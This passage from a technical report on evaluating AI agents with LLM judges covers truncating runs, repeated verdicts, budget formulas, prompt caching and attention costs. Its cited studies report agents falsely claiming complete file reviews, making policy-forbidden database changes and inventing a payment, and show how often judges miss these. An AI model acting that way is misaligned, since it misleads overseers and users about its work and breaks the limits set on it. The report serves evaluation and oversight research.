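Two judges scored 1,956 runs from three small open models. The judges always saw the task, the files and the final answer, and in some conditions they also saw the last 30% of the run or all of it. The table averages the detection results over the three agent models. AUC is the probability that a judge gives a false report a higher suspicion score than an honest one, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

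| Judge and input | Tokens per run | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, final answer | 1,160 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini, last 30% | 2,700 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini, full run | 4,960 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, final answer | 1,160 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, last 30% | 2,930 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, full run | 5,540 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Judging only the last 30% of the run gave results at least as good as judging all of it, and used a little over half the tokens. GPT-4o-mini did almost as well with the final answer alone, while DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from also seeing the steps just before it. Xu and colleagues suggest that the early steps mainly add noise, such as tool errors and drafts.

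Both judges are old models, and the question suits truncation unusually well because a false report is by definition in the final answer and the runs were short. In a related experiment on the tasks that could not be completed, two of the agents averaged 7.3 and 4.9 steps. Those agents used about 98,000 and 35,000 tokens per run, so even a judge that reads the whole run adds only about 5 to 15% more tokens. Truncation therefore saves few tokens here, and it would remove the evidence needed to find an early mistake.

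Truncation lowers accuracy more when the judge has to check what happened on screen. Li and colleagues compared OS-Themis with ZeroGUI, a method that shows the judge only the last two screenshots, on 1,409 computer-use runs. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the judge, ZeroGUI judged 79.6% of the runs correctly and OS-Themis 88.0%. With the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, OS-Themis reached 79.3%, so the large model was about as accurate with two screenshots as the small one was with OS-Themis.

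## Repeated judging: how many verdicts to buy for each run

An evaluator who has found a cheap judge can spend some of the savings on having it judge each run more than once. Whether the extra verdicts are worth their price depends on why the verdicts differ and what the evaluator wants to know.

A judge can give different verdicts on the same run because the software picks each token at random, according to the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When a judge reasons before its verdict, one different word near the start can lead it to check a different step of the run and reach a different conclusion. Verdicts can change even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, because tiny numerical differences between calls can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks first.

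Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. Judging the same answers again changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, although the total score moved by only about one point. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro made 50 such comparisons ten times each, also at temperature zero. All ten verdicts agreed on 40 of the comparisons, and on the other ten, two verdicts disagreed about a third of the time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an average flip rate of 13.6%. All three studies had models choose the better of two short answers, which produces many close calls.

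### Random and shared error

Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its errors are independent, so a mistake in one verdict doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of the verdicts are wrong, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. With five verdicts, it falls to 5.8%. If the judge is instead wrong about the same 20% of runs every time, because it always misses the same kind of mistake, the error rate stays at 20% however many verdicts the evaluator buys.

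Most judges make both kinds of error. If a judge is always wrong on 10% of runs and errs at random on one in nine of the others, a single verdict is again wrong 20% of the time, but a majority vote of three lowers this only to 13.1%, and a vote of five to 11.0%. Voting increases errors on runs that the judge usually gets wrong. If it gets a run wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

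*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 conversations collected from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which customer-service agents read and change the database of an airline or a shop. GPT-4.1-mini judged each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own check, which is based mainly on the final database, on only 56.2% of conversations. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed the check.

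Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations. In 11 of them, the agent had made a change that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that didn't qualify. The judge passed all 11, and adding the policy to its prompt made no difference. When it was given the full transcript instead of a shortened version, it caught one. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, still passed 6. When it also had the policy, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the correct conversations. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a database change with whether one had happened. Someone has to record in advance which tasks call for a change, but the program makes no model calls. This check is a better use of money here than a third or fifth verdict.

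High repeatability is weak evidence that a judge is right. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) points out that a judge comparing two answers would be perfectly repeatable if it always preferred the first one.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that shared error often affects two agents unequally, so comparing the agents doesn't fully cancel it. On SWE-bench, judges reported a significant improvement for eight pairs of agents where the reference results were inconclusive, and on τ-bench one judge confidently chose the worse agent.

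Lowering the temperature can replace random errors with errors that repeated calls share. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, separated the disagreement between identical calls from the effect of rewording the prompt. When they lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%, but the effect of the wording rose almost fivefold. Five votes with the same prompt at temperature zero would therefore mostly repeat the mistakes caused by its wording. Explicit reasoning raised the disagreement between identical calls of Gemma 4 31B from 1.3% to 9.3%, while the estimated overall error fell, so a judge that reasons may leave more random error for repeated calls to average out. These results also come from comparisons of short answers.

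### More verdicts or more runs

Many evaluators want to measure an agent's average score on a fixed budget that covers both runs and verdicts, so each repeated verdict leaves less money for additional runs.

Two kinds of variance matter. The between-run variance, b, measures how much runs differ in the score the judge would give them on average. The within-run variance, w, measures how much repeated verdicts on the same run differ. With N runs and R verdicts on each,

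variance of the mean score = (b + w/R) / N

A budget B pays for N = B / (c_run + R·c_judge) runs, where c_run is the price of a run and c_judge the price of a verdict. Substituting this for N gives

variance = (b + w/R) × (c_run + R·c_judge) / B

Multiplied out, this has two terms that depend on R. One is b·c_judge·R, which grows with each verdict, and the other is w·c_run/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

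best R = √( (c_run / c_judge) × (w / b) )

In OSWorld-Pro, a run costs $3.36 and a verdict costs $0.82, so the run costs 4.1 times as much. If the within-run variance is a quarter of the between-run variance, the best number of verdicts per run, R, is √(4.1 × 0.25) = 1.01, or one verdict. If the verdict cost a fiftieth as much as the run, with the same variance ratio, the best R would be √(50 × 0.25) = 3.5.

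When cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input, the first verdict on a run costs $0.82 and a second costs about $0.30, most of it for output. The table shows the variance of the mean score for the same total budget, scaled so that the variance with one verdict per run is 100.

| Verdicts per run | $3.36 run, every verdict $0.82 | $3.36 run, later verdicts $0.30 | Judge fifty times cheaper than the run |
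|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 108 | 96 | 92 |
| 3 | 121 | 99 | 90 |
| 5 | 150 | 108 | 91 |

Buying five uncached verdicts per run raises the variance by half, because the budget then pays for far fewer runs. Even free repeats could lower the variance by at most a fifth in this example, because they reduce only the within-run part. The variance changes little near the optimum, so an evaluator with a very cheap judge loses almost nothing by buying three verdicts per run instead of four.

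Since R has to be a whole number, when every verdict costs the same it can be chosen by comparing the price ratio c_run/c_judge times the variance ratio w/b with fixed thresholds. A second verdict is worth buying if the product is above 2, and a third if it is above 6.

### The variance ratio on agent runs

The prices are easy to look up, but estimating the variance ratio requires a pilot in which the judge scores the same runs several times. A few studies of agents report enough data to estimate it.

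Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review sets of files and checked whether the agents admitted leaving some unopened. For each of 774 incomplete reviews, Claude Opus 4.8 gave eight verdicts on whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. All eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, and an individual verdict differed from the majority about 2.3% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an agent had made a false claim or failed to mention the gap.

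*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) had judges repeatedly score records of agents working on GAIA questions. It measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For numerical scores, alpha is roughly the share of variance that comes from differences between runs, so w/b, the ratio of within-run to between-run variance, is about (1 − alpha)/alpha.

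| Study | What the judge read | Agreement between repeats | Estimated w/b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Im | the conversation, shortened if long | 98.2% of pairs | 0.2 |
| Smyth and colleagues | the final report and a list of files opened | 91.1% unanimous over eight verdicts | 0.05 |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, efficiency | the agent's record | alpha 0.93 | 0.07 |
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, most other scores | the agent's record | alpha above 0.70 | below 0.4 |

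When Smyth and colleagues repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts for each run, the share of misleading reviews had a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, which implies a small within-run variance. Their judge's task was also easy, because a program had already worked out which files the agent opened. None of these studies tested a judge that reads hundreds of screenshots or labels every step, and verdicts may vary more on those tasks.

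A second verdict is worth buying only if the judge costs less than a fortieth of the run when the ratio is 0.05, or less than a fifth when it is 0.4. The $0.82 judge costs about a quarter of the $3.36 run, so without caching, one verdict would be the better choice even in the noisiest of these cases.

Other evidence also suggests that judges vary less than the agents they score. In *VeriWeb* (2025), two judges each scored the results of web research agents eight times, and the standard deviation of the overall score was within about 1%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that an agent's score changed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of its runs was counted. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated an evaluation of one coding agent five times and traced 60.5% of the variance in its score to formal checks of whether the agent had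 finished the task. Half of the 32 test cases passed in some repetitions and failed in others.

The allocation rule can still give a higher number of verdicts for a judge that is badly wrong, because it doesn't account for shared error. Im spent about 4 cents per conversation and roughly a tenth of a cent per verdict. With a variance ratio of 0.2, the rule gives about three verdicts per conversation. The extra verdicts would make the estimate of the judge's pass rate slightly more precise, but that rate is about 95%, and the agents' success rate is 53% by the benchmark's own check.

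### When the runs already exist

If the runs are already paid for, c_run is zero and the formula gives R = 0, which in practice means giving every run one verdict before giving any run a second. With M verdicts spread evenly over n runs, the variance is b/n + w/M. The second term depends only on the total number of verdicts, so judging a set of runs once each always gives a lower variance than judging half of them twice each. Feng and colleagues derive an exact variance formula for dividing judge calls between items and repeats on a fixed benchmark. Applying it exactly requires the true variances, which an evaluator can only estimate from a pilot.

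Once every run has a verdict, the value of judging the runs again depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose an agent passes half of 305 runs and the variance ratio is 0.25. If the evaluator wants to estimate how well the agent would do on similar tasks, using five verdicts per run instead of one reduces the score's standard error from 2.9 percentage points to 2.6. If the evaluator only wants to know how many of these 305 runs succeeded, the between-run variance doesn't matter, and the standard error due to random judging falls from 1.3 points to 0.6. At $0.82 per verdict, the four extra rounds cost about $1,000, or $360 with caching.

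When an evaluator needs a reliable verdict on one run, such as a disputed failure, only the judge's error on that run matters, so judging other runs doesn't help. The evaluator can save money by stopping once the majority is settled. A vote of three needs a third call only if the first two disagree. With independent errors of 20%, this happens 32% of the time, so the vote takes 2.3 calls on average. A vote of five takes 3.6. At $0.82 per call, a vote of five costs $4.10 without early stopping and $2.98 on average with it, which is still nearly as much as the $3.36 run. Making the calls in sequence also lets later ones use the cache. Im's judge contradicted itself on only 1.8% of conversations, so a third call would rarely have been necessary, but voting would also have corrected very little.

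Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, use repeated verdicts to find the runs that need a closer look. Their judge decides several times whether an agent met each subgoal, and the majority verdict counts. If z is the share of "yes" verdicts on a subgoal, the variance of those verdicts is z(1 − z). The variance of a run's score is the sum of these variances divided by the square of the number of subgoals. With five subgoals, where the verdicts split evenly on one and are unanimous on the others, this is 0.25/25 = 0.01. On one airline task that an agent attempted 20 times, only two attempts had a large variance. In one of these, the agent invented a payment of $2,613, which kept it from making the booking and led to further errors.

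Voting can also be worse than a single call when the voting rule allows abstention. Feng and colleagues compared one call with a vote of four that used two wordings and both orders of the answers. Their main rule gave no decision when the vote was tied. They used earlier pilot calls to choose a strategy for each setting, then tested the choices on 120 new items. In the five settings they had specified in advance, the chosen strategy was right 5.9 percentage points more often than the other. Across all eight settings, choosing this way beat always voting by 3.4 points, but beat always making one call by only 0.9. In this test of short answers, an evaluator without a pilot would have done well to make one call instead of four.

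### Spending more on noisy items

Judging every item the same number of times wastes money, because some items get the same verdict every time and others don't. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, give the next rating to whichever item currently has the most uncertain average. When each item's variance σ² is known, their method, ROBIN, picks the item with the highest σ² divided by its number of ratings so far. As a result, each item's number of ratings ends up proportional to its variance.

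If B ratings are spread equally over K items, the noisiest item's average score has a variance of Kσ²/B, where σ² is that item's own variance. Under ROBIN, every item's average has a variance of about Σσ²/B, summed over all the items. If 10 of 100 runs have a σ² of 0.20 and the other 90 have 0.01, the variance under ROBIN is about a seventh of the noisiest run's variance under equal repeats. Saha and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, ROBIN's largest error in any average is at most about √(Σσ²/B × log(2K/δ)).

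In practice nobody knows the variances beforehand. A second method, ROBIN-HOOD, first rates every item equally often, then uses high estimates of the variances so that it doesn't under-sample an item whose first ratings happened to vary little. Its guarantee has the same form as the first method's, with a slightly larger logarithm and a constant factor.

Saha and colleagues tested both methods on 1,000 short answers from the HelpSteer2 dataset, which two small models had rated 30 times each on four qualities. They drew from these stored ratings to simulate budgets of 50,000 and 100,000 ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness, the largest error was 0.291 points with 100,000 ratings spread equally and 0.265 with only 50,000 allocated adaptively. They conclude that the adaptive method saves about half the ratings, though in their results it did so in four of the eight combinations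 of model and quality and fell somewhat short in the others.

The method suits short answers much better than long runs. The 50,000 ratings amount to 50 per answer, of which the warm-up uses about 20. At $0.82 per verdict, a warm-up of 20 would cost $16.40 per run, almost five times the price of the $3.36 run. The theorem requires an even longer warm-up, about 385 ratings per answer at this size, so it doesn't apply to the experiment. With a handful of verdicts per run, an evaluator can use the same idea without a warm-up by buying a third verdict only when the first two disagree.

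### Several judges at different prices

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices. They assign each item to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance for that item, and buy all of its repeats from that judge. The best way to divide the budget between items depends on the aim. With one judge, to limit the worst error, the number of repeats for each item should be proportional to its variance; to minimize the total squared error, it should be proportional to its standard deviation.

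Their algorithm, EST-IVWE, first estimates the variances, then applies the rule. Lee and colleagues prove that, for large budgets, its error matches that of an evaluator who knew the variances from the start, and no method can beat it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. It was more accurate than equal allocation on synthetic scores and on HelpSteer2. But they set the same price for all three judges in the HelpSteer2 test, so it doesn't show how much the rule saves when prices differ.

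The proofs also assume that every judge is right on average, which makes the rule risky for choosing between a strong judge and a cheap one. In OSWorld-Pro, a verdict from GPT-5.6-Luna cost about a sixteenth as much as one from Sol. A pass-or-fail verdict has a variance of at most 0.25, so the rule would choose Luna for any run on which more than about 1.6% of Sol's verdicts differ from its majority verdict. But repeated verdicts can't correct mistakes that Luna makes every time. On HelpSteer2, the error of EST-IVWE levelled off above zero, which Lee and colleagues write may be because the judges' average scores differed from the consensus.

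Different judges may make different mistakes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this on 141 short responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and differences between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Repeating identical calls addressed less than 0.5% of the variance. Using three judges with three prompts each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of a single call per response. Using five prompts and eight repetitions for each judge would cost 120 times as much as a single call and cut the error by only another 5%. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends testing whether a new judge adds information or merely repeats the others' verdicts, and calling specialists only on the items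 where they help.

Messing also reports that naive repetition produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as a better allocation of the same budget. Those figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key rather than by a judge. The repeated calls were the tested models' own answers, so the result supports covering more questions before repeating any, but it doesn't measure judge noise.

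On long runs, a mixed panel also costs more than the same number of repeats from one judge, because models can't share a cache. Each judge has to read the run once at the full rate, but it can reuse its own cache for a second and third wording if the wording comes after the record in the prompt. With three judges at Sol's prices and three wordings each, judging the $3.36 run would cost about $4.20.

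## Microsoft Foundry: prompt order, prefix caching and several criteria in one call

A second verdict on a run is cheap only if the judge call can reuse the run from the cache, which depends on how the evaluator arranges the prompt. In October 2026 Microsoft described how it had rearranged the judge prompts in Foundry, its platform for building and running AI agents. Foundry's evaluation service makes hundreds of thousands of judge calls a day.

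Microsoft reports savings on its own service from three changes. In calls that judge agents, moving the fixed instructions ahead of the data raised the cached share of prompt tokens from under 1% to about 70% on a typical day. A more compact output format cut the judges' output by about 30%. Scoring five or six criteria in one call, instead of one call per criterion, cut input tokens by 61 to 71% and waiting time by 36 to 46%.

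### Fixed instructions first

A typical Foundry judge prompt has a few thousand tokens of instructions, grading criteria and worked examples, which are the same for every row of a dataset. It also has a few hundred tokens of data that change with each row (the user's query, the agent's response and its tool calls). The old templates put the data near the top, between the instructions and the criteria, so the criteria and examples counted as new text in every call. The new templates put the data last.

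On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, the matching part also has to be at least 1,024 tokens long for any of it to come from the cache. Beyond that, the cache works in blocks of 128 tokens, so if two prompts share their first 3,000 tokens, 2,944 can come from the cache.

Microsoft says the discount on cached input is 50 to 90%, depending on the model. If 70% of the input is cached, the input bill falls by 35 to 63%.

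OpenAI recommends the same order for a judge that decides whether a chatbot's user was satisfied, and one deployment built this way also reached a cached share of about 70%. OpenAI deliberately keeps the fixed part of that prompt just above the minimum length for caching. Lengthening a short rubric to reach that minimum can save money. OpenAI calculates that, over ten calls, extending a 221-token prefix to 1,024 tokens with useful examples costs less than sending the short version uncached.

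Microsoft compared the old and new templates on six evaluators before releasing the change. Two of the evaluators, task adherence and intent resolution, judge agents. Microsoft defines task adherence as following through on tasks according to the system instructions, and intent resolution as identifying and addressing what the user wanted.

| Evaluator | Cache-hit gain | Rows with the same score |
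|---|---|---|
| Task adherence | 82% | 7 of 7 |
| Intent resolution | 79% | 7 of 7 |
| Groundedness | 76% | 6 of 6 |
| Retrieval quality | 51% | 5 of 5 |
| Response completeness | 40% | 7 of 7 |
| Coherence | 25% | 6 of 6 |

No score changed, but the samples are small. The 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of changed scores is about 8% for 38 rows, and 35% for one evaluator with seven rows.

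### Why long runs call for the opposite order

Caching the instructions saves money only in proportion to their share of the input, and Microsoft warns that this share shrinks as the data grows. With 3,000 tokens of instructions and 500 of data, up to 86% of the input can come from the cache. That limit falls to 23% with 10,000 tokens of data and to 3% with a 100,000-token run. With the same instructions, a cached share of 70% corresponds to about 1,300 tokens of data per call, so the agent records in Foundry's traffic are probably short.

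When a run is long, resending it is the expensive part. An evaluator can put the run first and the question last, so that all calls about that run begin with the same tokens. The instructions then come after text that differs between runs, so calls about other runs can't reuse their cached tokens.

Suppose an evaluator judges the imagined run of 100,000 tokens in six calls, one per criterion, each with its own 3,000-token rubric. Cached input again costs a tenth of fresh input, but this time writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the fresh rate.

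If the rubric comes first and is already cached from earlier runs, each call costs 300 units for the rubric and 100,000 for the run. If the run comes first, the first call costs 125,000 units to write the run to the cache and 3,000 to read the rubric, and each of the other five calls costs 13,000 in total. The table leaves out the verdicts, which cost the same in either order.

| Six criteria, input only | Cost | Share of run cost |
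|---|---|---|
| Rubric first, no caching | 618,000 | 84% |
| Rubric first, rubric cached | 601,800 | 82% |
| Run first, run cached | 193,000 | 26% |
| All six rubrics in one call, no caching | 118,000 | 16% |

For a run of L tokens, a rubric of G tokens and m criteria, with c as the cached rate, the two cached orders cost

rubric first = m(cG + L)

run first = 1.25L + (m − 1)cL + mG

With 3,000-token rubrics and two criteria, putting the run first is cheaper once the run exceeds about 8,300 tokens. With six criteria, the threshold drops to about 3,800 tokens. With one criterion and one verdict, the model reads the run only once, so caching the run saves nothing and putting the rubric first is cheaper.

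Prompt order makes a bigger difference at the newest prices. At Claude Fable 5.2's cached rate of 0.025, judging costs 160% as much as the run itself when the rubric comes first in the prompt, compared with 42% when the run comes first.

If a single 3,000-token rubric covers all six criteria, the prompt can start with the rubric, continue with the run and end with the name of the criterion to score. Calls about the same run then share everything except the last few words, and calls about different runs share the rubric. The input costs 176,800 units.

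### Write charges, lifetimes and parallel calls

The table gives the current rules from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's. Prices are multiples of the fresh input rate.

| | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | 1,024 tokens | 512 on the newest models, up to 4,096 on some older ones |
| Standard lifetime and write price | 30 minutes, 1.25 | 5 minutes, 1.25 |
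| Longer lifetime and write price | 12 hours, 2.5 | 1 hour, 2 |
| Read price | 0.05 or 0.1 | 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Who can share an entry | one organisation, within one region | one workspace of an organisation |

Google caches automatically, but its recent Gemini Flash models need at least 4,096 tokens. A 3,000-token rubric at the top of the prompt is too short to cache, but a long run easily meets the minimum. Developers can also create a cache explicitly, but they then pay for the time the tokens stay in storage, according to Google's *Context caching*.

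OpenAI's default settings can make judging more expensive than no caching at all. Since GPT-5.6, cache writes have cost extra, although OpenAI's earlier guide, *Prompt Caching 201*, describes caching as automatic and free of additional fees. By default, OpenAI writes everything up to the end of the latest message to the cache. With the rubric first, each of the six calls would then be billed at 1.25 times the fresh rate for a prompt that no later call repeats. The total is 772,500 units, more than the run itself cost. To avoid this, the developer can switch to explicit caching and end the cached part after the rubric. A judge that reads each run only once should also leave the run outside the cached part.

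From GPT-6.2 onward, OpenAI moves text in the request's top-level "instructions" field to the end of the input and charges the fresh rate for it on every call. A rubric in that field therefore can't serve as the cached start of a prompt, but the field works well for prompts that start with the run.

On Anthropic's API, putting the run first saves nothing if all six calls are sent at once, because each call writes its own copy of the run to the cache. The calls would cost 768,000 units in total, four times the intended amount. Anthropic and OpenAI let developers load the cache beforehand with a request that generates no output. The six calls can then run in parallel, for a total of 203,000 units including the initial write. That is 5% more than sending one of the six calls ahead of the others.

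A hundred parallel calls are harder to serve from the cache. OpenAI keeps entries on individual machines, and above 15 requests a minute some calls may go to a machine that doesn't have the entry. Anthropic searches back through at most 20 blocks of the prompt for an earlier entry, which affects judges that check a run only occasionally. If each step is a block and the judge checks every 25th step, each call misses the previous entry unless the developer also marks that earlier position.

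Batching the calls for a discount can cost more than running them at full price with caching. If Anthropic's batch system runs the six calls too far apart to share a cache entry, they cost 309,000 units after the 50% discount, 60% more than the cached calls at full price. With the one-hour cache and a cache hit on every call after the first, the same batch would cost 134,000 units.

### When a judge can reuse the agent's cache

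A judge that reads the run from the agent's own cache also avoids the charge for writing the run to a cache, and judging the six criteria would cost about 79,000 units.

A judge can reuse the agent's cache only if it uses the same model, opens with the agent's exact prompt and runs under the same organisation's account. An outside evaluator with its own account therefore can't reuse a developer's cache. Anthropic's API also requires the same workspace, so a developer who keeps agents and judges in separate workspaces can't reuse the cache there either.

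The prefix includes the agent's tool definitions, so the judge's request has to include them all, even if the judge needs none of the tools. On OpenAI's models, a setting can forbid tool calls without removing the definitions. On Anthropic's, changing the equivalent setting invalidates the cached messages, which contain the run, so the developer has to ask the judge in the prompt not to call tools. Adding a screenshot of the final result to a run that had no images also invalidates the cached messages.

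Changing the reasoning effort can also break the cache match, because the setting changes the text that the model receives before the run. Some newer models from both companies accept the change as a message at the end of the conversation, which leaves the earlier text intact. Anthropic's newer models also accept new system instructions there, so a developer can put the grading instructions after the run.

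There may be little time to do this. Anthropic measures the five minutes from the start of the last request that used the cache entry, so if the agent's final answer took four minutes to generate, the judge has about a minute left to start. OpenAI's thirty minutes leave more time, for example to run a test suite first.

If the agent summarised its history during the run, even a successful prefix match leaves out the steps that the summary replaced. If judging requires those steps, they have to be sent as uncached input.

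### Several criteria in one call, and shorter verdicts

Microsoft's composite evaluators process the data once and return all five or six scores together. With m criteria, G tokens of instructions per criterion and L tokens of data, separate calls use m(G + L) input tokens. Joining the old instructions into one prompt would save (m − 1)L of them. With five criteria, the saving would reach 61% only if the data were more than three times as long as the instructions for one criterion. In a typical Foundry call the data is much shorter than the instructions, so either the composite prompts state the criteria more briefly or Microsoft tested them on unusually long data.

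For the 100,000-token run, using one call for all six full rubrics still takes 81% fewer input tokens than six separate calls (118,000 instead of 618,000). It costs only 39% less than six cached calls with the run placed first in the prompt, because caching already removes most of the cost of rereading the run.

Reasoning tokens can change this comparison. If each of the six calls uses 5,000 of them, the calls add 150,000 units in total. A single call that uses 10,000 adds only 50,000 units, but that is a third as much reasoning per criterion.

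The compact output format is called TOON (Token-Oriented Object Notation). According to Microsoft's documentation, its rubric evaluators use TOON when they score each dimension of a response or conversation from 1 to 5. JSON, the usual format, repeats the field names for every dimension, while TOON lists them once in a table. TOON suits flat, uniform tables but not deeply nested output, and Microsoft turns it on only for some model families.

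A judge of long runs reads far more than it writes, so shortening its output saves relatively little. Microsoft argues that a 30% cut in output matters far more than the same cut in input, because output costs four to six times as much per token, but that holds for equal numbers of tokens. In OSWorld-Pro, the judge returned four labels for every step, which would fit well in a flat table. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 2,069 tokens per task, and cutting them by 30% would save 1.2 cents of the 62 cents each verdict cost. At higher effort, most of the output is reasoning, which a shorter answer format doesn't reduce.

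Decision models such as Jev do not write a verdict. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s new model helps AI agents judge their next move* (2026) describes another such model, Microsoft-Decision-1, which can grade agent actions against a rubric. It costs the same as Jev, $0.042 per million input tokens. If it accepts inputs this long, reading the run six times with the rubrics would cost 2.6 cents without caching, so prompt order would hardly affect the bill. Microsoft says it was competitive with GPT-5.6 Luna at assessing chat and agent responses, and 100 times faster.

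### Whether order and bundling change the verdict

Caching itself should not affect a verdict. Anthropic says the response is identical to the one a developer would get without caching, and OpenAI says caching doesn't change how the model generates output. But reordering the prompt or combining criteria in one call changes the model's input, which can affect its answer.

When the run comes before the question, the model processes it first, so the cached results for the run are the same for every criterion and the calls can share them. The judge might miss details it would have picked up if the criterion had come first, although having the question right before the answer may help. Putting the same short list of all six criteria at the top of every call would let the model process the run with the criteria already in context, at almost no extra cost.

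Microsoft's 38 unchanged scores are weak evidence on this point. Microsoft moved the data after the criteria, but judging a long run requires putting the data first. Its judge calls also typically contain only a few hundred tokens of data.

The advice on combining criteria conflicts even within Microsoft. Its composite evaluators score several criteria at once, but its training page *Implement LLM-as-judge evaluation for multi-agent systems* tells developers to split evaluation into specialised judges.

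Some evidence comes from a related technique that puts several items, rather than several criteria, into one judge call. Slator's *How to Balance Cost and Quality in AI Translation Evaluation* reports on experiments by Larionov and Eger that did this with translations. Putting 16 translations in each call and compressing the prompts cut token use by 95%. The effect on quality depended on the model. Mistral Small and Phi4 had modest error rates that varied with the number of translations per call. CommandR7B struggled with single translations but did surprisingly well with several.

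An evaluator can check a rearranged prompt by judging the same runs with both the old and new versions. If none of 300 verdicts changes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of change is about 1%. Some verdicts will probably change, though, because judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical prompts. The evaluator should therefore also run the old prompt twice, to see how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

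## DeepSeek-V4: what attention adds to the cost of reading a long run

Unless a run is long enough to incur a length surcharge, providers charge the same rate for its last fresh token as for its first. The last token takes more computation because the model has to relate it to all the text before it, a process called attention. On a long run, attention can take more computation than everything else the model does, and the memory it needs is a large part of what providers pay for when they cache text.

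### Why attention grows with the square of the length

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, it multiplies the token's representation, a list of numbers, by fixed weights. This takes the same number of operations for every token, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

For attention, the layer computes three more lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the results into weights, and adds up the earlier tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. When a model reads "test passed" at step 90 of a run, it can use this to draw on what the agent wrote at step 12 about what the test checked. The keys and values are the intermediate results that the KV cache stores.

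The 1,000th token needs about 1,000 comparisons per layer and the 100,000th needs about 100,000. An input of S tokens needs about S²/2 in total, so doubling its length quadruples the comparisons. For a model with N parameters and L layers of width d, the operations for the token at position s come to roughly

2N + 4Lds

The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The second counts about 2d operations to compare a query with one key and another 2d to add in one value, for every earlier token and every layer.

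For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with N = 70 billion, L = 80 and d = 8,192, the first term is 140 billion operations, and each earlier token adds 2.6 million. The two terms are equal at a position of about 53,000 tokens. Over a whole input, the average token has half the text before it, so the totals for the two terms are equal when the input is about 107,000 tokens long, slightly longer than the imagined run.

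| Input length in tokens | Operations to read it, in quadrillions | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 27 | 48% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,450 | 90% |

The cache's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the run. If the model stores 8 keys and 8 values for each token in each of its 80 layers, and each key or value consists of 128 16-bit numbers, a token takes up 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 80 = 327,680 bytes. The 100,000 tokens of the imagined run then need about 33 GB. The model's weights take up 140 GB at the same precision, so four such runs in memory at once need nearly as much space as the weights.

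### What this means for the judging designs

If each step adds the same number of tokens, a judge that reads a run of n steps once does attention work proportional to n². If it rereads the growing history at every step without a cache, the work is proportional to 1² + 2² + … + n², or about n³/3. With a cache, the model processes each token only once, so the total is again proportional to n².

The table gives the operations for the imagined run on the dense model, in quadrillions, including the verdicts.

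| Judging design | Attention grows with | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for the whole run | n² | 28 | 1,456 |
| Per step, full history, cached | n² | 33 | 1,741 |
| Per step, full history, uncached | n³ | 1,156 | 508,000 |

Lengthening a run from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the uncached judge's computation by about 440. At a constant price per token, the bill for judging would rise only 97-fold, so the provider would bear the difference.

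At 100 steps, the cached per-step judge does only 1.2 times as much arithmetic as the single call, but it costs 6.3 times as much when cached input is priced at a tenth of fresh input. At the last step, relating 1,000 new tokens to the 99,000 cached ones takes about 1% of the operations needed to read those 99,000 again. Even a cached price of 2.5% of the fresh price is above that share. But the provider also has to store the cache between calls and move it back to the chips. If it reloads the history for each of the 100 calls, it moves 1.6 terabytes in total.

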